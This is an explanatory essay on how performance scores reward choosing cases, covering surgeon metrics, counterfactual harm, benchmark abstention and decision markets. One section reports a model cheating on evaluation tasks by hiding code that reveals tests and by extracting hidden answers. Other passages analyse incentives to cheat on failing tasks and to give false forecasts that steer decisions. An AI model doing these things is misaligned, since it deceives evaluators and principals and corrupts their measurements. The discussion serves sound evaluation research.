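An obvious repair is to subtract an estimate $\hat{\mu}_0(X_i)$ of how each treated patient would have fared without surgery. This gives the *average effect on the treated*:

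$$\text{ATT} = \frac{\sum_i \big(Y_i - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i)\big) T_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Suppose the estimate is right on average for every type, which is a strong assumption. The same derivation then applies with $\tau$ in place of $\mu_1$, and the surgeon operates only on the type that benefits most. By Proposition 2, the regret is at most the total benefit that the best policy would have achieved, because the surgeon never operates on anyone whom surgery would harm and so does at least as well as operating on nobody. This guarantee is modest, and the surgeon still turns away anyone who would benefit a little less than the best candidates, because treating them would lower the average.

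### Three groups of patients

A hypothetical example shows how many deaths these choices can cause. A surgeon has 300 patients, 100 each with mild, moderate and severe disease. Surgery lowers survival from 98 to 95 per cent in the mild group, because the operation itself carries risks. It raises survival from 70 to 90 per cent in the moderate group and from 10 to 50 per cent in the severe one.

| Surgeon operates on | ATO | ATT | Lives saved |
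|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0.95 | −0.03 | −3 |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Moderate and severe | 0.70 | 0.30 | 60 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.19 | 57 |

The best policy is to operate on the moderate and severe groups, which saves 60 lives and has an ATO of 0.70. A surgeon who starts there can raise the score by changing the policy for one group at a time. Turning away the severe group raises it to 0.90, and 40 more patients die. Adding the mild group raises it to about 0.93, and 3 more die. Dropping the moderate group then raises it to 0.95, the highest possible, and another 20 die. The surgeon now operates only on the mild group, saving nobody and losing 3 patients who would have lived without surgery.

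Under ATT, the surgeon treats only the severe group and saves 40 lives. Treating the moderate group too would save 20 more lives but lower the score from 0.40 to 0.30.

Wang and colleagues also consider counting the survivors among treated patients without dividing by the number treated. This *total treated outcome* gives the surgeon no reason to turn anyone away, but the surgeon then operates on all three groups, because each mild patient who survives adds a point, even though almost all mild patients would have survived without surgery. In the example, this policy saves 57 lives. Dropping the division from ATT instead gives the total treatment effect, which is highest for the policy that saves 60.

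Wang and colleagues used two clinical datasets to calculate what a provider would do under ATO and ATT. They fitted a statistical model to each dataset and took its predictions as the true outcomes. The first dataset covered 7,264 of the patients in a larger stroke trial. According to the model, 1,360 of them would have benefited from adding high doses of heparin to aspirin. Under either score, the provider would give heparin to about one patient and achieve less than 1 per cent of the available benefit. The second dataset covered horses with colic. The provider would operate on 19 per cent of them under ATO, with no overall benefit, and on 0.4 per cent under ATT, with about 5 per cent of the available benefit.

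The model leaves out revenue and costs. A real hospital needs income, so it would not cut its practice to one patient. In New York and Pennsylvania, the number of bypasses rose. The evidence from those states supports the model's prediction about which patients surgeons would prefer, but not its prediction about how much they would reduce the number they treat.

### Questions that a model declines to answer

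A language model that can reply "I don't know" also chooses its cases. Graders can score it by *attempted-only accuracy*, the share of right answers among the questions it answered, or by plain accuracy over all questions, where declining earns zero.

The two scores can rank models differently. SimpleQA tests models on short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with as few incorrect ones as possible. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, and the last two are calculated from them.

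| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted-only accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 points | −51 points |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Attempted-only accuracy has the same form as ATO, with answering as the treatment and a right answer as the good outcome. Plain accuracy has the form of the total treated outcome. This parallel is an inference, since Wang and colleagues write about hospitals, schools and businesses, not language model tests, but their derivation also applies here. Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of being right on 10 questions, 80 per cent on 40 and 30 per cent on the remaining 50. It maximises attempted-only accuracy by answering only the first 10, but maximises plain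 accuracy by answering all 100, including the 50 it will probably get wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some response always has at least a small chance of being right. They argue that this is one reason models continue to state falsehoods confidently. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but a reply of "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer containing false statements.

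Their proposal is to penalise errors and to put the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, answering earns on average

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, and the model in the example does best by answering the first 50 questions and declining the rest. The penalty does the work that the untreated outcome does in ATT, because it makes a bad answer worth less than no answer. An evaluator has an easier task here than a health regulator, however. The value of not answering is something the evaluator can simply set, whereas nobody knows how a treated patient would have fared without surgery.

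Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would carry little weight against the many others that reward guessing. They concede that the ideal penalty would depend on how much harm an error does in use, which varies by task and user. Their proof concerns the best way to take a test. How much it explains about real models depends on how strongly developers select for benchmark scores, which the proof does not establish.

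A model that declines to answer is not necessarily gaming the score. OpenAI found that its reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more SimpleQA questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o did, and suggested that they may have used their reasoning to recognise what they did not know. In the example, a surgeon who turns away mild patients is also right to do so. But an average over attempted cases rises just as much when a surgeon or a model avoids cases they should have taken.

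### Runs that an evaluator discards

An evaluator can also change a score by deciding which cases to count. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to make such a decision in June 2026 when it estimated the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

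METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these runs.

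| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly once and cheats six times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure and 75 per cent if the evaluator discards the cheating runs. The task is beyond the model's time horizon at the first rate and within it at the second.

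A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it would have solved the task without cheating. Counting these runs as failures gives the same result as assuming it never would have, and counting them as successes gives the same result as assuming it always would have. Discarding them means assuming it would have done as well as in its honest runs, which is unlikely if it tends to cheat when it is stuck. This reading is an inference, since METR does not describe the choice in terms of counterfactual outcomes.

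Discarding also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or longer. METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

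METR's choice differs from the surgeon's because METR, not the model, decides whether to leave a run out. Nothing in METR's account suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to get runs discarded. But the discarded runs still aren't a random sample, because the model's behaviour determines which runs METR discards. The average over the remaining runs can therefore be wrong even if the model has no incentive to influence it.

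If developers trained a model on a score that discarded every run with detected cheating, the model could have an incentive to cheat openly on tasks it expected to fail, because those runs would not count toward its average. A surgeon can similarly protect a success rate by turning away the sickest patients. Counting the discarded runs as failures removes this incentive, although cheating that the evaluator misses still counts as a success.

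## Scoring against what would have happened without treatment

Wang and colleagues remove ATT's incentive to turn patients away by adding up the effects of surgery instead of averaging them. The resulting score, the *total treatment effect*, is

$$\text{TT} = \sum_i \big(Y_i - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i)\big) T_i$$

where $\hat{\mu}_0(X_i)$ is again the regulator's estimate of the patient's untreated outcome. Each operation now changes the score only by its own result. In the three-group example, operating on a moderate patient adds 0.20 on average, whoever else the surgeon treats, so the surgeon no longer gains by treating only the severe group.

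The general argument needs two assumptions. The estimate must be right on average for every type of patient, and the surgeon must know nothing relevant about a patient that the regulator doesn't. The expected score for $n$ patients is then

$$n \sum_x P(x)\,\pi(x)\,\tau(x)$$

The sum is the average gain in welfare per patient compared with treating nobody. Whatever maximises the score also maximises welfare, so regret is zero (Proposition 3). This is still true if the surgeon can't treat everyone. With time for 150 operations, the surgeon treats all 100 severe patients and 50 moderate ones, saving 50 lives.

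The regulator doesn't need to know how well surgery works, because the treated patients' outcomes show that. The estimate of untreated outcomes can also be imprecise, since random errors cancel on average, though not in any one year. In the example, the score has an expected value of 60 and a standard deviation of nearly 6 because of chance differences in who survives. The result assumes the surgeon cares only about the expected score, and a surgeon who dislikes uncertainty might avoid patients whose results are hard to predict.

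Every score needs some information about untreated outcomes. For example, 90 per cent of a certain group might survive surgery in each of two cities, while without surgery 70 per cent would survive in the first and 98 per cent in the second. A score that uses only treated patients' results gives surgeons the same incentives in both cities, so they make the same choice in both and are wrong in one. Wang and colleagues extend their result on ATO's unlimited regret to any such score, unless the regulator knows of some link between the two outcomes, for example that the patients who do best with surgery would also do best without it.

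### Where the baseline comes from

The regulator could estimate untreated outcomes, the *baseline*, from a separate set of patients in a clinical trial or ordinary medical records. Medical researchers already use such data to build risk scores. The data need not include the surgery, so a trial of an unrelated drug would do if its untreated patients resembled the surgeon's. But the data must include every type of patient the surgeon sees, the patients' recorded characteristics must account for why some went untreated, and patients of the same type must fare equally well without surgery in both groups.

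The last condition can fail as other care improves. If better medicines raise untreated survival in the moderate group from 70 to 92 per cent, the surgeon still gets credit under the old baseline for saving 0.20 lives per operation, although each operation now loses 0.02 lives on average.

A regulator might adjust for risk by comparing a surgeon's results with those of other surgeons who operated on similar patients, rather than with what would have happened without surgery. An exactly average surgeon would then score zero for every operation, whether it harmed a mildly ill patient or saved a severely ill one. This removes the reason to avoid severely ill patients, but it doesn't encourage the surgeon to choose patients who would benefit.

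The regulator could also use the surgeon's own untreated patients as the baseline. This requires some untreated patients of every type, but a surgeon who responds to TT as intended treats everyone in the moderate and severe groups. Requiring surgeons to leave some of these patients untreated may be unethical. The surgeon can also influence the baseline by choosing who goes untreated. If these are the frailest patients in each group, the regulator will underestimate how well the others would have done without surgery, and the surgeon's results will look better than they are. Wang and colleagues suggest that in practice a regulator might combine data on the surgeon's untreated patients with outside data.

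### Ranking hospitals

TT gives an individual surgeon the right incentives but is a poor way to rank surgeons or hospitals. In the hypothetical example below, hospitals A and B are equally good at treating each group. Hospital C is better, raising survival by 25 points in the moderate group and 45 in the severe one.

| Hospital | Mild, moderate and severe patients | TT | Weighted TT |
|---|---|---|---|
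| A | 100, 100, 100 | 60 | 0.20 |
| B | 50, 50, 200 | 90 | 0.20 |
| C | 30, 30, 30 | 21 | 0.23 |

Hospital C comes last on TT because it has fewer patients, and B beats A only because more of its patients belong to the group that gains most from surgery. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each patient's contribution by a weight

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\text{share of type } x \text{ in a reference population}}{\text{share of type } x \text{ in the hospital's population}}$$

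where $n$ is the number of patients at the hospital. With a reference population of equal thirds, B's severe patients count half as much as they otherwise would and its moderate patients twice as much. Unlike ATT, this score divides by all patients, treated or not, so a hospital can't raise it by turning away people who would benefit.

By Theorem 1, any positive weights leave regret at zero, because they can't turn a benefit into a harm or the reverse. This assumes that the hospital can treat everyone it wants to. Operating on a moderate patient adds twice as much to B's weighted score as operating on a severe one, so if B had time for only 50 operations, it would choose the moderate patients and save 10 lives. If it were scored on plain TT, it would choose the severe patients and save 20.

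By Theorem 2, the weighted score ranks one hospital at least as high as another if the first gets results at least as good with every type of patient. If no hospital's treatment harms any type, the score also ranks hospitals correctly by their average effect on the reference population. Without that condition, the ranking by average effect can be wrong. For example, a hospital's treatment might raise survival by 30 points in half the reference population and lower it by 30 in the other half, for an average effect of zero. If the hospital declines to treat the second half, it scores 0.15, ahead of a hospital that raises survival by 10 points in both. That ranking seems defensible, since the first hospital's patients gain more on average.

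The theorem also assumes that patients a hospital declines would fare equally well at any hospital, and that hospitals don't control who counts as their patient. People admitted with a heart attack fit the second assumption better than people referred for bypass surgery. The choice of reference population is partly political because it determines which patients count most in the ranking.

### When the surgeon sees more than the regulator

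Let $u$ stand for whatever the surgeon knows about a patient but the regulator doesn't, and let $\mu_1(x,u)$ and $\mu_0(x,u)$ be the patient's expected outcomes with and without surgery, given everything the surgeon knows. The surgeon should operate when $\mu_1(x,u)$ is greater than $\mu_0(x,u)$. But an operation earns $\mu_1(x,u) - \mu_0(x)$ on average, where $\mu_0(x)$ is the baseline for everyone who looks the same to the regulator. The surgeon therefore operates when the patient's expected outcome with surgery is better than the regulator's baseline, even if that patient would be expected to do better without surgery.

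For example, the severe group might consist of two halves that only the surgeon can tell apart. The group as a whole still has survival rates of 10 per cent without surgery and 50 per cent with it.

| Severe patients | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery | True effect | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Other 50 | 0.01 | 0.88 | +0.87 | +0.78 |

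Surgery harms the first half of the severe group, but the regulator expects only 10 per cent of severe patients to survive without it. Operating on the first half therefore adds 1 point to the score but causes 3.5 more deaths. The best policy now saves 63.5 lives, 20 in the moderate group and 43.5 in the second half of the severe group. The surgeon who maximises TT saves 60.

The regulator can't detect the problem from the total. When the surgeon treats the whole severe group, the errors in the two halves cancel and the score is 60, the same as the number of lives saved. A surgeon who left the first half untreated would save 63.5 lives but score 59.

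A wrong decision is possible only when the treated outcome lies between the two baselines, as 0.12 lies between 0.10 and 0.19. If 25 per cent of the first half survived surgery, operating would be right, and if 8 per cent did, the surgeon would have no reason to operate. The opposite mistake is failing to operate on patients whom surgery would help, and it affects those who are frailer than the regulator thinks. Surgery that raises such a patient's chance of survival from 1 per cent to 6 per cent lowers the score by 0.04.

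Wang and colleagues measure the surgeon's advantage as the average gap between the two baselines, which they call $\gamma_{\text{marg}}$ and which is written $\gamma$ here:

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mu_0(X) - \mu_0(X,U)\big|$$

In the example, the gap is 0.09 for every severe patient and zero for the others, so $\gamma$ is 0.03. Theorem 3 limits regret to $2\gamma$, which is 0.06 lives per patient, or 18 lives among 300 patients. The actual loss is 3.5 lives.

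The proof depends on how far the score for a whole policy can be from the policy's true value. If the error is never more than $e$ per patient, the policy the surgeon prefers can look at most $e$ better than it is, and the best policy at most $e$ worse, so regret is at most $2e$. Wang and colleagues set $e = \gamma$, but $e = \gamma/2$ is enough. The regulator's baseline is right on average, so its overestimates and underestimates have equal totals, and each accounts for half of $\gamma$. This tightens the bound from $2\gamma$ to $\gamma$.

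The bound on regret can't be any tighter, because Proposition 5 constructs cases with regret as close to $\gamma$ as you like. In one, half the patients have an outcome of −10 without treatment and 0 with it, while the other half have 10 without treatment and 1 with it. The regulator can't tell the two halves apart and uses a baseline of 0 for both. Treating the first half earns the provider nothing, so it may leave them untreated, and each of them misses a gain of 10. Treating the second half earns the provider 1 point per patient but leaves each patient 9 worse off. The average loss is 9.5, and $\gamma$ is 10.

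In medicine, the size of $\gamma$ depends on what the regulator doesn't record. Wang and colleagues point out that smoking affects the risk of heart disease far more than moderate drinking does, so a regulator who records smoking may lose little by not recording drinking. But sex hormones and diabetes compound each other's effects, so leaving one out could matter a great deal.

The losses can be greater if the baseline comes from the surgeon's own untreated patients. Suppose the surgeon leaves five patients in the second half of the severe group untreated and operates on the other 95 severe patients. The five have a 1 per cent chance of survival, so the regulator uses 0.01 as the baseline for the whole severe group. The surgeon's score then averages about 45 lives saved among severe patients, when the true number is about 36. The regret bound now replaces $\gamma$ with a larger quantity: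 for each patient, the widest gap in untreated outcomes between that patient and anyone who looks the same to the regulator. The gap is 0.18 for severe patients, so the bound rises from 18 lives to 36.

### How more data can lead to worse decisions

Wang and colleagues used the horse-colic and stroke data to test the effect of missing information. They varied the information used in the regulator's baseline, while the provider always knew everything recorded about each case.

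| Baseline depends on | Horses treated | Gain per horse | Stroke patients treated | Gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All characteristics | 24% | 0.148 | 19% | 0.025 |
| Age (horses), age and sex (people) | 62% | 0.100 | 50% | −0.064 |
| Nothing | 62% | 0.100 | 48% | −0.049 |

The gains are averages over all cases, including untreated ones. This includes the figures 0.147 and 0.025, although the paper's text describes them as the average benefit among those who would benefit. A horse counted as 1 if it lived and −1 if it died, so the gain of 0.148 means about 7 more survivors per 100 horses, and 0.100 means 5. For stroke patients, the outcome was a score from −4 to 3 that combined death, recovery and side effects.

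With a poor baseline, TT still did more good than harm for horses, but for stroke patients it was worse than treating nobody. Even ATO did better for stroke patients, because it led the provider to treat almost none of them. A score that encourages providers to treat everyone who seems to benefit depends more on an accurate baseline than one that discourages treatment does.

Taking age and sex into account increased regret for stroke patients by about a fifth. Wang and colleagues call this *regret amplification* and compare it to a known problem in causal inference, where adjusting for more characteristics can increase bias if others remain hidden.

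A small hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A surgeon has 200 patients:

| Patients | Number | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, robust | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Young, frail | 50 | 10% | 80% |
| Old | 100 | 60% | 90% |

The regulator can't observe frailty. With a single baseline of 45 per cent for all patients, the surgeon rightly declines to operate on the robust young patients, since only 40 per cent of them survive surgery. If the regulator adjusts for age, the baseline for young patients drops to 30 per cent. Operating on the robust ones then raises the score, and 5 of them die who would have lived without surgery. The new baseline is closer on average to patients' own chances of surviving without surgery, and $\gamma$ falls from 0.175 to 0.10. But for the robust young patients, whom surgery harms, the baseline has moved from above their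 40 per cent surgical survival rate to below it.

Better data did help eventually. When characteristics were added to the baseline from most to least informative, regret in the stroke data fell considerably before half of them were included. In the horse data, it was close to zero after only a few, though this may be partly an accident of the small sample. A regulator adding one characteristic at a time still can't assume that each addition is an improvement. Wang and colleagues question the age-specific transplant rates that the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services uses to assess organ procurement organisations, because these organisations may also choose cases based on characteristics that the rates ignore.

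The outcomes here also came from a statistical model. The stroke data came from a randomised trial, so hidden differences between treatment groups are less of a worry, but the linear model explained only 26 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The horse data did not come from a trial, and vets may have chosen surgery for unrecorded reasons. The experiments show that regret amplification can occur with realistic combinations of characteristics, but they do not show how often real regulators would encounter it.

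### Patients made worse off

Even a perfect TT score says nothing about how many individual patients a treatment harmed, because gains for some cancel losses for others. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that a decision-maker should care about this. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. For every 100 patients, this gives:

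| Patients who would | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only if treated | 30 | 40 |
| Survive only if untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

In both cases 80 patients survive and TT is 30. But treatment 2 kills 10 people who would have lived without it, and Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

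They define harm relative to a default action, here no treatment. If $U_0$ is how well off a patient would have been under the default and $U_a$ how well off they are after action $a$, the expected harm and benefit are

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, U_0 - U_a)\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, U_a - U_0)\big]$$

The average effect is always $b - h$, which is $0.30 - 0 = 0.30$ for treatment 1 and $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$ for treatment 2. To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from its expected utility, so any positive $\lambda$ favours treatment 1. The measured harm depends on the default used for comparison, and standard care might be a better default than no treatment when judging a negligent doctor.

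Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies it by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, because the trade doesn't reduce the market risk, and it may cancel the investment instead. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return, because it distinguishes losses it causes from losses she would have suffered anyway.

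They also applied the idea to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose with the greatest average effect, a lower dose reduced calculated harm by 90 per cent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. But calculating harm required an assumption, built into the fitted model, about how the same patient would respond at different doses. A different model could match the same trial results and give a different figure for harm.

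Richens and colleagues' Theorem 4 applies to any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome, including an ordinary reward model trained on human feedback. If there are at least two alternatives to the default action and their possible outcomes overlap enough, there is some environment in which maximising the objective leads to needless harm, even after retraining in that environment. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good on average and less harmful.

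The proof uses two environments with the same observable statistics that differ only in which outcomes go together in the same patient. The objective therefore ranks the actions identically in both, and the action it ranks highest is needlessly harmful in one of them. This resembles the example of the two cities, except that a regulator could distinguish the cities by collecting data on untreated patients, whereas no trial can distinguish these environments. An agent that penalises harm would do better only because the theorem assumes that the agent already knows the correct causal model.

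### Objections to counting harm

The main objection to counterfactual harm is that even a trial can't measure it, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives an example in which 49 per cent of treated patients recover and 21 per cent of untreated ones do. The treatment might have harmed nobody and helped 28 per cent, or it might have harmed 21 per cent and helped 49 per cent. A larger trial would not narrow this range.

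In general, if a share $p$ survives with treatment and $q$ without it, the share harmed lies between

$$\max(0,\, q-p) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(q,\, 1-p)$$

In Richens and colleagues' example, $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.5 for both treatments, so harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. They suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown, which ensures the agent is cautious enough. But that limit is the same for both treatments, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that harms nobody.

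*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) identifies which criteria avoid this problem. Suppose a loss depends on every potential outcome, and the recorded characteristics account for who received which treatment. Then we can determine the average loss from data if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The effect $Y(1) - Y(0)$ is additive, which is why a regulator can estimate TT. A penalty for killing someone who would otherwise have lived is not additive, because it applies only when $Y(0)$ is survival and $Y(1)$ is death.

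Koch and Imai show that when there are only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss based on the decision and its actual outcome. Counterfactual losses that can be evaluated from data therefore add nothing new to a choice between treating and not treating, but they can when there are three or more options. For example, if a judge may release a defendant, impose supervision or detain them until trial, an additive loss can penalise detention when release would have led to no crime, and this can change which policy is best. If the outcome is binary and we assume the treatment never harms anyone, every counterfactual loss becomes additive.

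Dawid and Senn also object on ethical grounds, calling the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". If the goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, any rule that sometimes chooses differently from the one that maximises recoveries will result in fewer recoveries. With Richens and colleagues' treatment 2 as the only option, an agent with $\lambda$ above 3 would leave everyone untreated to avoid killing 10 people in every 100, and 30 more would die than if everyone were treated. A defender could reply that a death caused by a doctor is worse than a death from disease, and that $\lambda$ represents how much worse. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, consider this reply and say that they promote neither approach. But they point out that patients almost never learn which of the four groups they belonged to, so nobody can check afterwards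 whether such a policy achieved its aim.

They contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a patient receives a treatment whose expected outcome, given what is known about the patient, is worse than that of no treatment. Operating on the first half of the severe group is harmful in this sense because it lowers survival from 19 to 12 per cent, a drop that a trial could detect if it recorded what the surgeon knows. Treatment 2 causes no interventionist harm if nobody can predict whom it will kill, because it then raises each patient's chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

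Better information can narrow the disagreement. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people harmed when patients' characteristics are known, and points out that a treatment with no average effect can still harm many people. Suppose the survival rate is 50 per cent with or without treatment, so that treating everyone could harm anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of patients. A blood test then divides them into two equal groups. Treatment raises survival from 20 to 80 per cent in the first group and lowers it from 80 to 20 per cent in the second. Treating everyone must therefore harm at least 30 per cent of all patients, while treating only the first group harms at most 10 per cent.

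Sometimes patients' own choices reveal such a difference. Imagine that no blood test exists, but outside the trial half of patients choose the treatment and half decline it, and 80 per cent of each group survive. In the trial, 50 per cent of treated patients survived. If the trial drew on the same population, half of them would have chosen treatment anyway, and 80 per cent of those survived. That means only 20 per cent of the others survived, so the treatment harms many of the people who would have declined it. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, use such data to narrow the limits on harm. Sarvet and Stensrud show that the data raise the lower limit on harm in exactly the cases where they also help someone who only wants to maximise survival. In the example, both sides would let patients choose.

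*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), a reply to Mueller and Pearl, argues that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Cases like Dawid and Senn's remain disputed because the data don't determine the amount of harm, so the answer depends on further assumptions.

Such assumptions may be easier to defend for some AI systems than for medicines. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help an expert classify cases by narrowing down the possible answers. A system causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate the average harm or put bounds on it. A designer can then look for settings that keep the average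 harm below a chosen level.

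## Scoring advice when only one action is tried

A surgeon chooses a treatment and a regulator scores the result, whereas an adviser only forecasts what each option would lead to. Someone else, the *principal*, picks an option and then grades the adviser. The principal can check only the forecast for that option, because nobody tried the others. Since the forecasts determine the choice, the adviser can influence which forecast the principal will check.

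### How an accuracy score can reward a lie

Scoring is easier when a forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a chance of rain $p$ and loses $(p-y)^2$ points, where $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes that the chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so the adviser gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the adviser's honest belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. Squared error is strictly proper. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat payment of $5 is proper too, although it gives an expert no reason to be accurate.

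The second term, $q(1-q)$, is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects. It is largest when $q = 1/2$ and zero when $q$ is 0 or 1. An adviser can reduce it by steering the principal towards an option that is easier to predict, whereas a weather forecaster cannot change it.

For example, suppose the adviser knows that option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.05. The principal takes whichever option has the higher forecast and scores that forecast by squared error.

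| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option taken | Chance of success | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.05 | B | 5% | 0.0475 |

Calling A hopeless cuts the adviser's expected loss by four fifths. The principal then tries only B and never tests the false forecast for A. The adviser's forecast for B is honest. Over many such decisions B would succeed 5 per cent of the time, as forecast, so the dishonest adviser would have a better record than an honest one.

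Although B usually fails, the adviser would be equally happy to recommend an option that succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Squared error treats success and failure alike, so the expected error would still be 0.0475. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), cites a result by Othman and Sandholm (2010) that no score with this symmetry lets a principal reliably identify and take the best option. Hudson is concerned with AI systems whose predictions influence the events they predict. A principal could try to avoid this influence by asking for a separate prediction for each possible response, but that gives the system a reason to steer the response.

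The problem arises only when the outcome depends on the action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that a principal can score a recommendation against an external outcome whether or not they follow it. For example, we can score advice to take an umbrella once we know whether it rained, even if the person advised didn't take one.

### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 to combine advice from many people. In the kind of prediction market he used, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves the forecast's score. A decision market runs one such market for each option. The principal takes the option with the best final forecast and cancels the markets for the others.

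In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. A trader agrees with B's figure but believes A's should be 70. Correcting only A's figure earns the trader nothing, because the manager still hires B and cancels A's market. But if the trader also pushes B's figure below 70, the manager hires A and the trader is paid for the correction. The trader loses nothing on the false forecast about B, because B's market is cancelled.

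Later traders may not correct such a mistake. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the forecasts for two options are 80 and 30 per cent. A trader who believes the correct probabilities are 80 and 75 per cent can profit by raising the second forecast to 81, which makes the principal take the worse option. The next trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting that forecast.

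### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the principal to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the option taken. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. If the principal takes option $a$ with probability $d_a$ and the adviser then loses $(p_a - y_a)^2/d_a$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_a-y_a)^2\big]}{d_a} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[(p_a-y_a)^2\big]$$

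The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same loss as if the principal had tried every option, and gains nothing by steering the choice. In the two-option example, honest advice has an expected loss of $0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875$. Calling A hopeless raises the expected loss to $0.6 + 0.0475 = 0.6475$, no matter how unlikely the principal then is to choose A.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives proportionally more weight to questions with a lower chance of being marked, students expect the same grade as if the assistant had marked every question.

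In a decision market, strict properness requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. Suppose the principal would never choose a particular option after some final forecast. Two traders who disagree only about that option would then expect the same score from any given report, so the same report would be best for both, even though it can't be honest for both. There are exceptions with a single adviser, but Chen and colleagues show that they are rare and doubt that they have any practical use.

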